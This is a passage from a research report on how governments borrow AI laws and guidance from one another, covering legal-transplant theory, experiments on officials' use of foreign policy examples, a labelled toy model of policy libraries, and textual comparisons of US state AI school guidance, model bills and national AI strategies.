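Lawyers disagree about what a country gets when its drafters copy a foreign text. Alan Watson thought that rules move easily and that most legal change is borrowing. For example, rules on married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to the law of the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from there to other western states. He concluded that the tie between a society and its law is much looser than people assume. He thought it would be fairly easy to write one basic code of private law for the whole Western world.

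Legrand (1997), in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, argued that only the words of a rule move between countries. A rule also includes its meaning, which comes largely from the judges and lawyers who apply it, and they read it through their education, language and legal tradition. Readers in another country give the text a new meaning, so the original rule has not been transferred.

A dispute about contract law shows how Watson and Legrand differ. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had reported that English and Scottish lawyers, while working on common contract rules, found they had opposite habits of thought even where they seemed to agree. Watson considered this too academic, because practising lawyers and business people notice differences in rules but hardly ever differences in thinking. Legrand considers the habits of thought part of the rule.

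Watson later replied that he had always accepted that a rule changes when another country adopts it, so he and Legrand disagree partly about the meaning of "transplant". They also disagree about what a shared text does over time. Watson thought it might well bring legal thinking in different countries closer together, while Legrand expected the local culture to absorb it. Both could be right about different parts of an AI law. Legrand's argument is strongest for phrases such as "appropriate human oversight", which mean little until a regulator or court applies them. It is much weaker for a compute threshold, because 10²⁵ operations is the same number everywhere, although officials still have to decide which computation counts.

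Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked for the consequences of importing law in data from 49 countries. They classed ten as origins, which had developed their formal legal systems mostly at home: England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and four Nordic countries. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Berkowitz and colleagues separated the recipients that had adapted the law to local conditions, or whose population already knew its basic principles, from those with neither advantage. They expected the second group to show a "transplant effect", in which people do not use law they find unfamiliar, so nobody demands good courts, and judges and lawyers have little reason to improve the law.

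Berkowitz and colleagues then tested how well this history predicted "legality", their term for the effectiveness of a country's legal institutions. An influential earlier study of the same 49 countries had stressed legal families, and some economists concluded from it that poor countries should import English-style common law, which protected investors best on paper. Berkowitz and colleagues found that how a law arrived predicted legality better than the family it came from. The transplant effect also held back economic development substantially, but only by weakening legal institutions. The effect of legal families depended on how they measured legality.

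For a ministry that uses a library of foreign examples, this suggests that adapting a foreign law matters more than choosing the best one. The evidence has limits, though. Someone had to judge whether each country was "familiar" with a law or had "adapted" it, and some origins are debatable, so Berkowitz and colleagues also ran the tests with the United States counted as a transplant. Countries that adapted foreign codes may already have had more capable officials, who would have built better courts anyway. The study also covers whole legal systems, many of them imposed by colonial powers, so a single AI statute that a parliament chooses freely may do better.

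### Copying the form without the function

Governments sometimes adopt laws that they can't apply. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, explain this by isomorphic mimicry. In biological mimicry, a harmless snake may have the colours of a venomous one, so predators leave it alone. "Isomorphic" comes from sociologists who study why organisations in the same field come to look alike. A weak ministry can similarly protect its funding and reputation with a modern law, a strategy and a new agency, as long as the people who reward it look at these and not at what they achieve. Building real capacity is slower, costs more and brings no extra reward, so the ministry can stay weak for decades while its institutions appear to improve.

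Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock add that ambitious laws can make things worse. If a new agency has to do far more than it can, its staff learn to ignore the rules or get round them, and the habit is hard to reverse. The staff of an AI authority with a dozen employees could easily develop this habit if they had to review impact assessments from every bank and hospital.

Other research has found the same gap between rules and practice. Strang and Chang, whom Simmons and colleagues cite, found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues don't think the other governments necessarily ratified in bad faith, since governments may sincerely accept a norm that they can't afford to carry out. Weyland (2011), in *Cambio institucional en América Latina*,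 reports that people often don't reliably comply with institutions that Latin American countries borrowed from rich ones. Informal practices guide what people do instead, and the gap persists.

A library could encourage mimicry because it makes the form of a law easier to copy. A search returns the text of an incident-reporting duty in seconds, but doesn't provide the investigators and budget that make it work. The library also gives governments a place to display what they have adopted. The OECD could counter this by asking contact points to list the staff, budget and number of cases alongside each law. Some governments would leave those fields empty, which might lead other ministries to doubt that the law is enforced.

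### A toy model of five designs

None of these theories says whether a library makes laws more alike overall. A small invented model shows what that depends on. Suppose that countries choose among five designs for AI regulation. Without a library, 30% choose a general law with risk levels (A), 20% separate rules for each sector (B), 20% liability for damage (C), 15% licences for the largest models (D) and 15% voluntary guidance (E). Since these designs differ in kind and not in strictness, the standard deviation is of no use. A better measure is the probability that two countries picked at random have the same design, which is the sum of the squared shares:

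0.30² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.215

Suppose half of the countries use a library. In one version, the library features design A so prominently that 60% of users choose A and 10% choose each of the others. In the other version, the library leads 20% of users to each design. Each design's share among all countries is the average of its shares among users and non-users. In the first version, A's share is (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45.

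| Design | No library | Library favours A | Library spreads users evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general law with risk levels | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B: sector rules | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C: liability | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D: licences | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| E: voluntary guidance | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Probability that two countries match | 0.215 | 0.279 | 0.204 |

The last row follows from the same formula:

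0.45² + 2 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.279

0.25² + 2 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.175² = 0.204

So a library with the same contents and number of users makes laws more alike or less alike depending on what it displays. If the remaining users spread evenly over the other four designs, the break-even point is about 31% of users choosing A, barely more than the 30% who would have chosen it anyway. Braun and Gilardi (2006) similarly concluded about diffusion in general that "convergence is only one possible outcome".

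In a third version, suggested by the OECD's regional ranking, the library favours A in one region, as before, and B in another, where 60% of users choose B and 10% choose each of the others. Two countries match with probability 0.279 in the first region and 0.254 in the second. But a country from the first region matches one from the second with probability 0.204, which is lower than without any library.

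This crude model assumes that users follow the display and that non-users never copy users. It also assumes that a design is the same in every country that adopts it, which Legrand would deny. Even if half the world used a library that strongly favours one design, the probability of a match would rise by only about six percentage points. A real effect could be much smaller and therefore hard to detect.

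### Observations that would tell the theories apart

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) show how to separate the mechanisms by measuring each one differently. They studied three kinds of anti-smoking rule in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under similar local rules, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had acted. For competition, they used the number of people within ten miles who were not under such rules, relative to the city's own population, because restaurants feared losing smokers to the next town. For coercion, they looked at state laws, including those that barred cities from making their own rules.

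Shipan and Volden found that all four mechanisms mattered. When they considered imitation alone, a rule in the nearest bigger city tripled the odds that a city would adopt one too. When they included the other mechanisms, the increase shrank to about 58%, since much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities. Imitation also faded within a couple of years, while learning and competition lasted. Smaller cities learned less from others and imitated more, probably because they had fewer professional staff. This is a concern for AI policy because the ministries with the fewest staff have the most use for a library, and they may also be the most likely to imitate.

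However, researchers can't simply apply Shipan and Volden's measure of learning to AI law. It counts opportunities to learn, not results. They defend it on the grounds that cities rarely repealed anti-smoking rules and that health research showed the rules worked. AI rules do not yet have that record, so a rule's adoption by many countries is not evidence that anyone has learned. Researchers would have to look for more specific signs of learning.

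| Explanation | What one would expect to see in AI laws |
|---|---|
| Independent choice | Countries with similar problems adopt similar rules, even without contact |
| Learning | Adoption increases after good results and decreases after bad ones |
| Competition | Countries follow their rivals for AI investment, soon after these act |
| Coercion | Countries that depend most on a donor or export market adopt what it favours |
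| Emulation | Adoption follows prestige, language or shared history, often without a budget |
| Mental shortcuts | Drafters rely on one early, famous law and keep details that do not fit |

Ministries that consult a library probably borrow more than others anyway, so comparing users with non-users would overstate the library's effect. A better test is whether drafters start borrowing from newly prominent documents when the OECD changes the ranking in its library. That would show that the display affects what they copy, rather than only helping them find the same European text sooner.

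The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems provides another test of these theories. Among governments that copied the original dates, one that wants to learn would check whether its own technical standards are ready. One that wants to match the EU, for prestige or market access, would probably copy the new dates. One anchored to the 2024 text would keep the old dates.

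## Experiments that show officials what other governments have done

Neighbouring governments often adopt similar policies, but adoption records rarely show whether this is because neighbours tend to be alike or because they hear more about each other. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which officials hear about which examples. Researchers have done this with mayors, councillors, state legislators and civil servants, mostly recording which links they clicked or which programme they said they would choose. One experiment, in Brazil, checked what the governments were actually doing more than a year later.

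### Reminder letters in Brazil

Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy, and every four years the national confederation of municipalities holds a convention in Brasília for those who have just won an election. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the confederation at the 2016 convention. Out of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants, they randomly invited 881, by email and text message, to a session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation but could attend the rest of the convention.

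In a 45-minute session, an experienced Brazilian presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, showed the mayors a sample tax reminder letter, and summarized studies of such letters from several countries. She stressed three features that had worked elsewhere: stating the deadline, mentioning fines and audits, and telling people that most taxpayers pay on time. Each mayor received a short policy brief.

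Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns and reached at least one official in 81% of them. About 32% of the towns whose mayors were not invited used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised the probability of using one by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Tax officials reported much the same increase as mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just trying to please the interviewers. The session did not change the towns' use of online procurement, which the presenter had not discussed.

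### Being offered information and receiving it

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Mayors with a university degree were 15 percentage points more likely to attend and might have sent reminders anyway, so Hjort and colleagues could not just compare mayors who came with those who stayed away. The fair comparison is between all the mayors who were invited and all those who were not, because invitations were assigned at random.

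Imagine 1,000 mayors in each group. Among the uninvited, 317 use reminders. Among the invited, 379 attend, and if attending adds 10.3 points, about 39 of them start using reminders who otherwise would not have. The invited group therefore ends up with 356 users, or 35.6%. The invitation alone raised use by about 4 points. Researchers get the effect of attending by working backwards from this smaller number:

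effect of attending = effect of the invitation / share who attended = 3.9 / 0.379 ≈ 10.3

The division is valid only if the invitation did not affect mayors who stayed away. The researchers later emailed these mayors a link to the brief, but few clicked on it.

The smaller number matters more to anyone who pays for a curated library, because ministries can choose whether to use it. If only 10% of ministries used the library and it affected them as strongly as the session affected the mayors, adoption would rise by about one percentage point. The mayors were also easy to reach because they had already travelled to the convention, whereas a busy ministry has to find the library and work through it.

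It is less clear what changed the mayors' minds. Some may have learned only that reminder letters exist, though a third of the towns already used them. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. That would be encouraging for AI policy libraries, which have many examples but few results. Still, officials do seem to have remembered some of the evidence. The presenter had given 12% as the main estimate of how much the letters increase tax compliance. Officials' guesses in the uninvited group were off by about 7 points on average, and attending the session reduced the error by 1.4 points. Tax officials' guesses also improved, although they had not been at the convention, so the information must have spread within the town hall.

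The session increased the use of reminders but made these towns slightly less alike. Beforehand, 31.7% of towns used reminders, so there was a 56.7% chance that two towns picked at random both used them or both didn't (0.317² + 0.683²). With use at 35.6%, the chance falls to 54.1%. When most governments lack a policy, persuading a few to adopt it increases variation. Use would have to pass 68% before the towns were more alike than at the start. Many AI rules are at a similarly early stage, so a library could influence governments for years and still make their laws less alike.

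### Examples from far away

Weyland's account of the Chilean pension model implies that officials pay most attention to examples from nearby countries. A library could correct this if officials do so only because they hear about those examples more often, but it can do much less if they believe that policies from distant countries would not work for them.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian local officials, about half of them mayors, to estimate how much a preschool programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own town. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them for the result of one of four studies, which had followed 130 children in Jamaica, 1,420 in Colombia, 123 in Michigan and 4,667 across the United States. Officials bid 45 tickets on average, worth about $36, and about four more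 for the large studies than for the small ones. They bid only 0.4 tickets more for the studies from Jamaica and Colombia, whose incomes are closer to Brazil's, than for the American ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

Their beliefs followed the same pattern. Officials who saw a result formed a new estimate that was roughly a weighted average:

new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study result

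An official who expected a gain of 0.42 standard deviations (the average guess) and then read about a gain of 0.20 would lower their estimate to about 0.35. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but almost equal weight to studies from poorer and richer countries.

The officials still gave too little weight to sample size. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one. Suppose an official gives the Jamaican result a weight of one third and the old estimate two thirds, which is odds of 1 to 2. If precision depends only on sample size, a rational learner's odds for the Colombian result would be 10.9 times as high, which is a weight of about 84%. The officials' odds were only 1.8 times as high, which would give a weight of about 47%.

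Cruz and Pereira, in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, studied the effect of distance directly, using data from two earlier experiments. In the first, 1,103 German councillors and mayors received an invitation to an online seminar on cutting their town's carbon emissions to net zero. Each was randomly assigned an invitation from either a German or a British local politician, who would describe their own town's experience. Those invited by a German were 3.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link (p = 0.07), but no more likely to look later at a campaign in which cities commit to net zero.

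Cruz and Pereira conclude that there is no reliable evidence of a preference for nearby examples. I would read the German result a little more cautiously.

Their figures imply that only about one official in ten clicked, so a gap of 3.3 points would be large relative to that rate if real. But the data are compatible with anything from no gap to almost 7 points.

The second experiment gives a clearer answer. In February 2018 Welcoming America, a non-profit, emailed 18,741 local US politicians about a certification programme for places that integrate immigrants well. The email described the experience of Salt Lake County in Utah, an early adopter. Among the 6,713 who opened it, every additional 500 km from Salt Lake County was associated with a 0.2-point rise in the probability of clicking, which is indistinguishable from zero. Distance also made no clear difference among politicians in Utah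 and the states around it. Cruz and Pereira could not randomise distance, so they adjusted for population, immigration and voting patterns.

The best evidence that policymakers prefer findings from their own country comes from people who work on development policy. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) surveyed 172 government officials and staff of international organisations, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented school programmes whose features varied at random. For government officials, each extra percentage point of estimated gain in enrolment multiplied the odds of choosing a programme by 1.05. Evidence from their own country, rather than from another region of the world, multiplied the odds by about 1.4. That is equivalent to about 6.4 extra points of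 enrolment (1.05^6.4 ≈ 1.4), more than a typical cash-transfer programme achieves. In a later version, Vivalt and colleagues estimate 5.8 points.

The same officials gave no clear extra weight to evidence from another country in their own region (the estimate was 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9). So officials may value evidence from home highly and treat most foreign evidence alike. That would fit the Brazilian results, since Hjort and colleagues had no Brazilian study to offer, and the hint of a preference for compatriots in Germany. But Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that American education officials preferred studies from places similar to their own.

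This suggests that ranking regional examples first in the OECD toolkit could affect what officials borrow. If officials had strong preferences of their own, they would scroll past a neighbour's policy to find one they trusted more, or ignore a distant one. Without such preferences, they are more likely to use whatever appears at the top. They may also fail to notice that a distant country's rule depends on a regulator or market their own country lacks.

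### Party and political support

Welcoming America's email also contained a randomised endorsement. Both parties in Salt Lake County had supported the programme, so the organisation could truthfully attribute the endorsement to Republicans, Democrats or both. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, found that about 38% of politicians clicked overall, and that they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to click when the endorsement came from the other party than when it came from their own. An endorsement from both parties did no better than one from the other party alone, even in places with close elections, where a compromise should appeal to voters. Pereira therefore suspects that party loyalty explains more of the gap than politicians' guesses about the policy's content.

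Ideology also matters. Pereira describes a survey experiment, published by Butler and colleagues in 2017, in which more liberal local officials took more interest in a liberal policy, though this depended on whether members of their own party were already carrying it out.

It is hard to say how this would work between countries. A library entry names a government and usually no party, but ministers often know which governments share their politics, and some may react to a European law as the politicians in Pereira's study reacted to the other party. The effect may also change as AI becomes more contested. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan but later developments have made this less certain. If governments borrow mainly from political allies, a library with entries from every country could still produce separate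 clusters of similar laws.

### Results matter most, and AI libraries rarely have them

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested 15 features of an example at once. In November 2025, the researchers asked 1,713 American local government employees to imagine working for a fictional city and to compare pairs of invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Tables described the programmes by features such as the size of the effect, the cost, the place of the study and the political climate, all varied at random. With enough choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by itself.

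| Change in the description | Rise in probability of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (not significant) |

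Where the study took place, whether in the city itself or a foreign country, also had little influence. Employees rated the evidence for a programme as more credible when the programme's effect was large, even if the method was the same. Fewer than 1% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and participants were unusually well educated and mostly Democrats, so the exact numbers may not hold for other officials.

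Most entries in AI policy libraries lack information about a policy's effects, which influenced these employees most. Officials who use the libraries may instead choose a policy for its practical fit or political support, or because the law is famous or the organisation that lists it is well regarded. Spohn and colleagues did not test what officials do when every example lacks results.

Vivalt and colleagues found that the government officials they surveyed would accept a programme with a gain 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended it. A ministry might therefore give more weight to advice from a trusted professor at home than to several foreign documents.

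### Cities that drop what works

Even good local evidence often doesn't change what governments do. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. The trials tested changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The cities helped to design the new versions and cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance. They adopted the tested version after 27% of the trials.

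The results of the trials had surprisingly little to do with which versions cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the versions with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that had done worse than the control. They adopted versions with larger effects more often, but the difference could have been chance. Cities were much more likely to adopt a version if they had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. They did so in 14 of 21 cases (67%), compared with 6 of 52 (12%) when the letter was new. Researchers and staff of such units had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

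Cities were not randomly assigned to these two kinds of trial, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as wide within the same city, and for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. Rewording a monthly letter is easy, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. When asked what would help, city employees ranked priority from leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had more influence in towns that already sent some kind of message to taxpayers.

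If this holds for AI, ministries will mostly borrow rules they can attach to something they already have. A country with an active data protection authority might give it a new duty to review automated decisions, while one with a strong product safety agency might start by regulating AI in machines. Both could use the same library and end up with different laws. Once passed, though, a law is more likely to last than a city's new letter, because it stays in force until someone repeals it, while the letter is dropped if nobody acts to keep using it.

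### From reminder letters to AI law

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a large experiment that did concern AI. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, the researchers worked with a think tank to email all 7,300 or so American state legislators. Some received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Legislators who got a story were 30% more likely than the control group to follow a link or sign up for an online seminar, and those who got the facts responded at about the same rate as those who got a story. Stories about ethics drew as much interest as stories about competition with China.

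Schiff and Schiff also found more interest in states that had not yet passed any AI law, and much more in well-staffed, well-funded legislatures. Well-staffed ministries may likewise use a library more than the ministries that need it most. However, none of the emails presented another government's law as a model, so the experiment shows how to get legislators' attention but provides little evidence of what they would copy. Researchers at Penn State also emailed federal lawmakers, and Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports that stories may help get their attention too.

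The Brazilian result is the best reason to think that exposure can change policy, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and several randomised trials had shown that they work. A mayor who likes the idea can have the tax office send them. An AI law needs the agreement of several ministries and a parliament, firms will lobby against parts of it, and no trial has yet shown that such a law reduces harm. A presenter also answered the mayors' questions for 15 minutes, at an event run by an organisation they trusted.

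Participants in these experiments usually heard about one policy, whereas an official who searches a library sees several competing designs. The experiments provide little evidence about how people choose among ten real laws, especially when an AI model can answer questions about each. The closest experiment asked participants to choose between two invented programmes, and their choice had no consequences.

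An experiment like the Brazilian one would be too small to detect a modest effect if it were run with national governments. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise of 4 percentage points from a base of 32%, researchers would need about 2,200 governments in each group, and the world has fewer than 200 countries. If half of them were invited to use a library, the experiment would be likely to detect only an effect of about 20 points or more.

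There are far more searches than countries, so the OECD could test the effect of its ranking by randomizing the order of search results. A few thousand searches would be enough to detect a 4-point difference in what officials open, but it would take much longer to learn whether the ranking influenced any statutes.

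## Comparing the texts and dates of policies

Experiments on officials cannot show whether whole policies have become more alike, so researchers also have to compare the policies' wording, to see who used whose text, and their dates, to see who acted first. American schools provide the best case in AI policy so far, because one non-profit initiative offered a template to every state education department.

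### Four ways to compare two texts

Suppose that two countries adopt these rules:

- Developers must report serious incidents to the regulator within 72 hours.
- Developers may report serious incidents to the regulator within 30 days.

A reader sees immediately when one country's policy requires something that another's only allows. Software can miss this difference, and each method of comparison gives a different result.

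| Method | What researchers compare | Result for the two rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | Runs of identical words, often ten or more | The longest shared run has seven words, so there is no match at ten | Misses paraphrases |
| Sentence embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent meaning | Probably a close match | Can overlook a small word that changes the legal effect |
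| Hand coding | Answers to fixed questions, such as "Does the text cover incident reporting?" | A match, unless coders also ask whether reporting is compulsory | Depends on the questions and on the coders' care |
| Citation counts | Sources that each document names or links to | Nothing to compare | Shows that drafters knew a source, but not what they took from it |

A looser kind of word matching counts the characters someone would have to delete or insert to turn one sentence into the other. By this measure, the two rules are almost 90% alike.

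The OECD's search software uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers. To compare two lists a and b, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. This method can recognise a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original.

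### A template for school guidance

Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science teaching and receives money from technology companies, helped to launch TeachAI in 2023. TeachAI's toolkit includes sample guidance on AI that schools and education departments can adapt. Oregon published the first state guidance in August 2023, and by August 2026, 35 states and Puerto Rico had published guidance. This guidance isn't legally binding, though organisations often treat such documents as if they were.

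*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared all 36 documents, 1,539 pages in total, using all four methods. Two of the researchers answered 30 questions about each document, agreed on 86% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. An AI model then checked the results and flagged 145 of the 1,080 answers. After rereading, the researchers decided that 60 of the flagged answers were wrong. That is about one in 18 of all the answers, even after two people had agreed on them. One of the researchers had helped to write Washington's guidance, which is among the most cited.

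The documents cover many of the same topics. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 35 of the 36, all but New Jersey's three-page document. Preparing students for work and "personalised learning" each appear in 86%. Fewer contain a plan or timeline for putting the advice into practice (56%) or mention funding (47%). Only 22% discuss AI companion apps, and most of these date from 2026 or were updated that year, so some of the differences reflect when each state last revised its text.

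Of the 36 documents, 28 (78%) cite TeachAI, as many as cite the federal Department of Education and almost as many as cite FERPA, the federal law on student records. But the common topics may not come from TeachAI. FERPA and COPPA, a law on children's data online, apply in every state, and cheating is a concern in every school, so states would probably have covered privacy and academic integrity without a template.

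Wording is better evidence of borrowing. Wyoming reproduced TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues also counted 6,239 shared ten-word sequences across the documents, but this total overstates the copying because the sequences overlap. A copied passage of 200 words contains 191 of them, so 33 such passages would be enough to produce the total. Some matches may be quotations from the same federal law.

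Outside the common core, the states relied on very different sources. Of the 328 sources they cited, 219 appear in only one document. Memon and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of states with the Jaccard index:

overlap = sources that both cite / sources that either cites

The average was 0.13, or about one source in eight. Two states that each cite 19 sources, the median, would reach this figure if they shared four or five. Much of the overlap comes from the most popular sources. Based on how many states cite each one, two states picked at random would share an average of 2.7 of the top five (FERPA, TeachAI, the Department of Education, COPPA and ISTE, a professional association). States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than states far apart.

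States also learned from each other, though mostly from a few early publishers. The documents contain 61 citations of other states, with Oregon, Washington and North Carolina among the most cited. States said they were taking something specific in only eight of these citations. Wisconsin, for instance, marked material as "borrowed from" Washington. Most of the others are footnotes or entries in a list of resources.

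Memon and colleagues found little evidence that states' priorities followed from their population, resources or politics. Only one of their 16 tests showed a clear link. States that discuss tribal communities have a much larger share of Native American students (a median of 10.3%, compared with 0.4% in other states). States with large rural populations were no more likely to mention rural schools. With only 36 documents, such tests can easily miss a moderate difference, and the coding recorded only whether a topic appeared, not what the state had decided about it. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that officials will adapt a template to local needs.

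Of the 22 guidance documents that name contributors, 21 cite a non-profit, but only seven list one as a contributor. These credits suggest that teachers, administrators and department staff did most of the work and used the non-profits' publications as a reference. Memon and colleagues think that shortages of time, money and expertise may explain this reliance on outside material. During the pandemic, too, most state education departments lacked the capacity to guide schools on remote teaching and turned to outside resources.

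A template can also spread beyond the office that first copies it. Alabama's guidance includes a policy for school districts with a blank for the district's name, and Ohio also offers its schools a model policy. Thousands of districts could end up with similar rules, and comparing state documents would not reveal the similarity.

It is unclear how much difference TeachAI made. A useful test would compare the 28 documents that cite it with the eight that do not, to see whether the 28 are more alike. Even this test would be imperfect, because departments that cite TeachAI may differ from the others in size or in when they wrote their documents.

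### Model bills in state legislatures

Bills provide much less evidence of copying. The conference paper *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* analyses more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Legislators often reintroduce bills that failed in an earlier session, or submit the same text in both chambers, which probably explains much of the repetition.

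In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, looked for copies of three model bills in 1,804 state and federal bills. They split each text into sentences, kept those of at least ten words, and counted two sentences as similar if their characters matched by 80% or more. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in it. At the 80% threshold, the two invented rules on incident reporting would match even though one uses "must" and the other "may".

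| Model bill | Origin | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Civil Rights Act | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday model bill | Reportedly Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | American Legislative Exchange Council, August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

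The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits the section on data security. The ACLU had endorsed the bill. Bills similar to Workday's text appeared only in state legislatures. Four bills resembled the American Legislative Exchange Council's model, all in states with no bills similar to either of the other two texts.

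In total, at most 25 of the 1,804 bills (about 1.4%) met the threshold for high similarity to a model. The true number of similar bills could be higher, because the researchers cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords and may have missed copied text elsewhere. The threshold also excludes bills that borrowed only a few sentences. An earlier investigation by the news site The Record had found similarities between Workday's text and a Connecticut bill, but they amounted to fewer than ten sentences.

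### Why guidance may be easier to copy

Three of the 36 school documents (8%) reuse TeachAI's template, while only 1.4% of the bills closely resemble a model bill. But most of the bills could never have matched a model bill, because they set up task forces or deal with deepfakes, schools or policing. Only 319 put duties such as audits and impact assessments on developers and users of AI. If all 25 similar bills were among these 319, the rate for this group would also be 8%. The two studies also use different standards for what counts as a copy, so they can't show exactly how much more often officials copy guidance than model bills.

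There are still good reasons to expect guidance and statutes to differ. An education department can publish guidance on its own authority, much as a Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters, whereas legislators can change a bill at every stage. A sentence that fits badly also does less damage in guidance than in a statute, which a court may have to apply, so drafters need to adjust a statute to the state's existing code and agencies. This would explain why definitions spread more easily than other provisions, because a definition of "artificial intelligence" works much the same way in any state's code, while a section on enforcement has to name a particular agency and its powers.

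Model bills can also attract organised opposition. After The Record reported on Workday's text in early 2024, advocates campaigned against it, and the number of similar bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues think the coverage and the campaign may have contributed to the fall. A department that copies a paragraph on plagiarism is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

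Few of the Navigator's entries in 2022 were laws, and officials can copy other kinds of text more freely. If the OECD's toolkit makes governments' policies more alike, the similarity will probably appear in strategies and guidelines long before it does in statutes.

### National strategies and the meaning of shared words

National AI strategies already share some features, but a toolkit that appeared only in 2026 did not cause this. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies and found support for research in 71, ethical AI in 68, a goal of building national capacity in 61, and a goal of becoming a leader in AI in 59. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and only 15 include national security. Fewer than 30 propose public consultations or focus on legislation.

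These counts show how common each element is, but not whether strategies have converged. The chance that two randomly chosen strategies agree on an element, calculated as for the Brazilian towns, is 92% for research support and 57% for human-rights goals, where the lowest possible value is 50%. Convergence would mean that these percentages rose over time, but Faveri and Bhasin instead plotted the number of strategies with each element by year. They acknowledge that this makes 2019 look important because 18 of the 74 strategies date from that year. They also excluded 11 strategies that were not in English, which may have made the sample look more uniform.

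Faveri and Bhasin's comparison of national and regional strategies bears more directly on whether governments use templates. National strategies in Africa matched the African Union's strategy most closely, and only two national goals were missing from it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity used the regional document as a blueprint. But a long regional strategy that covers almost every topic will contain most national goals, whichever was written first. The African Union endorsed its strategy in July 2024, after members such as Egypt and Rwanda had published theirs, so in those cases the countries may have influenced the regional strategy.

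Even identical words can refer to different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tend to occur within 15 words of each other in policy texts from the EU, the United States and China. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, with the EU regulating a product that needs certification, the United States a system to be optimised, and China a part of social order.

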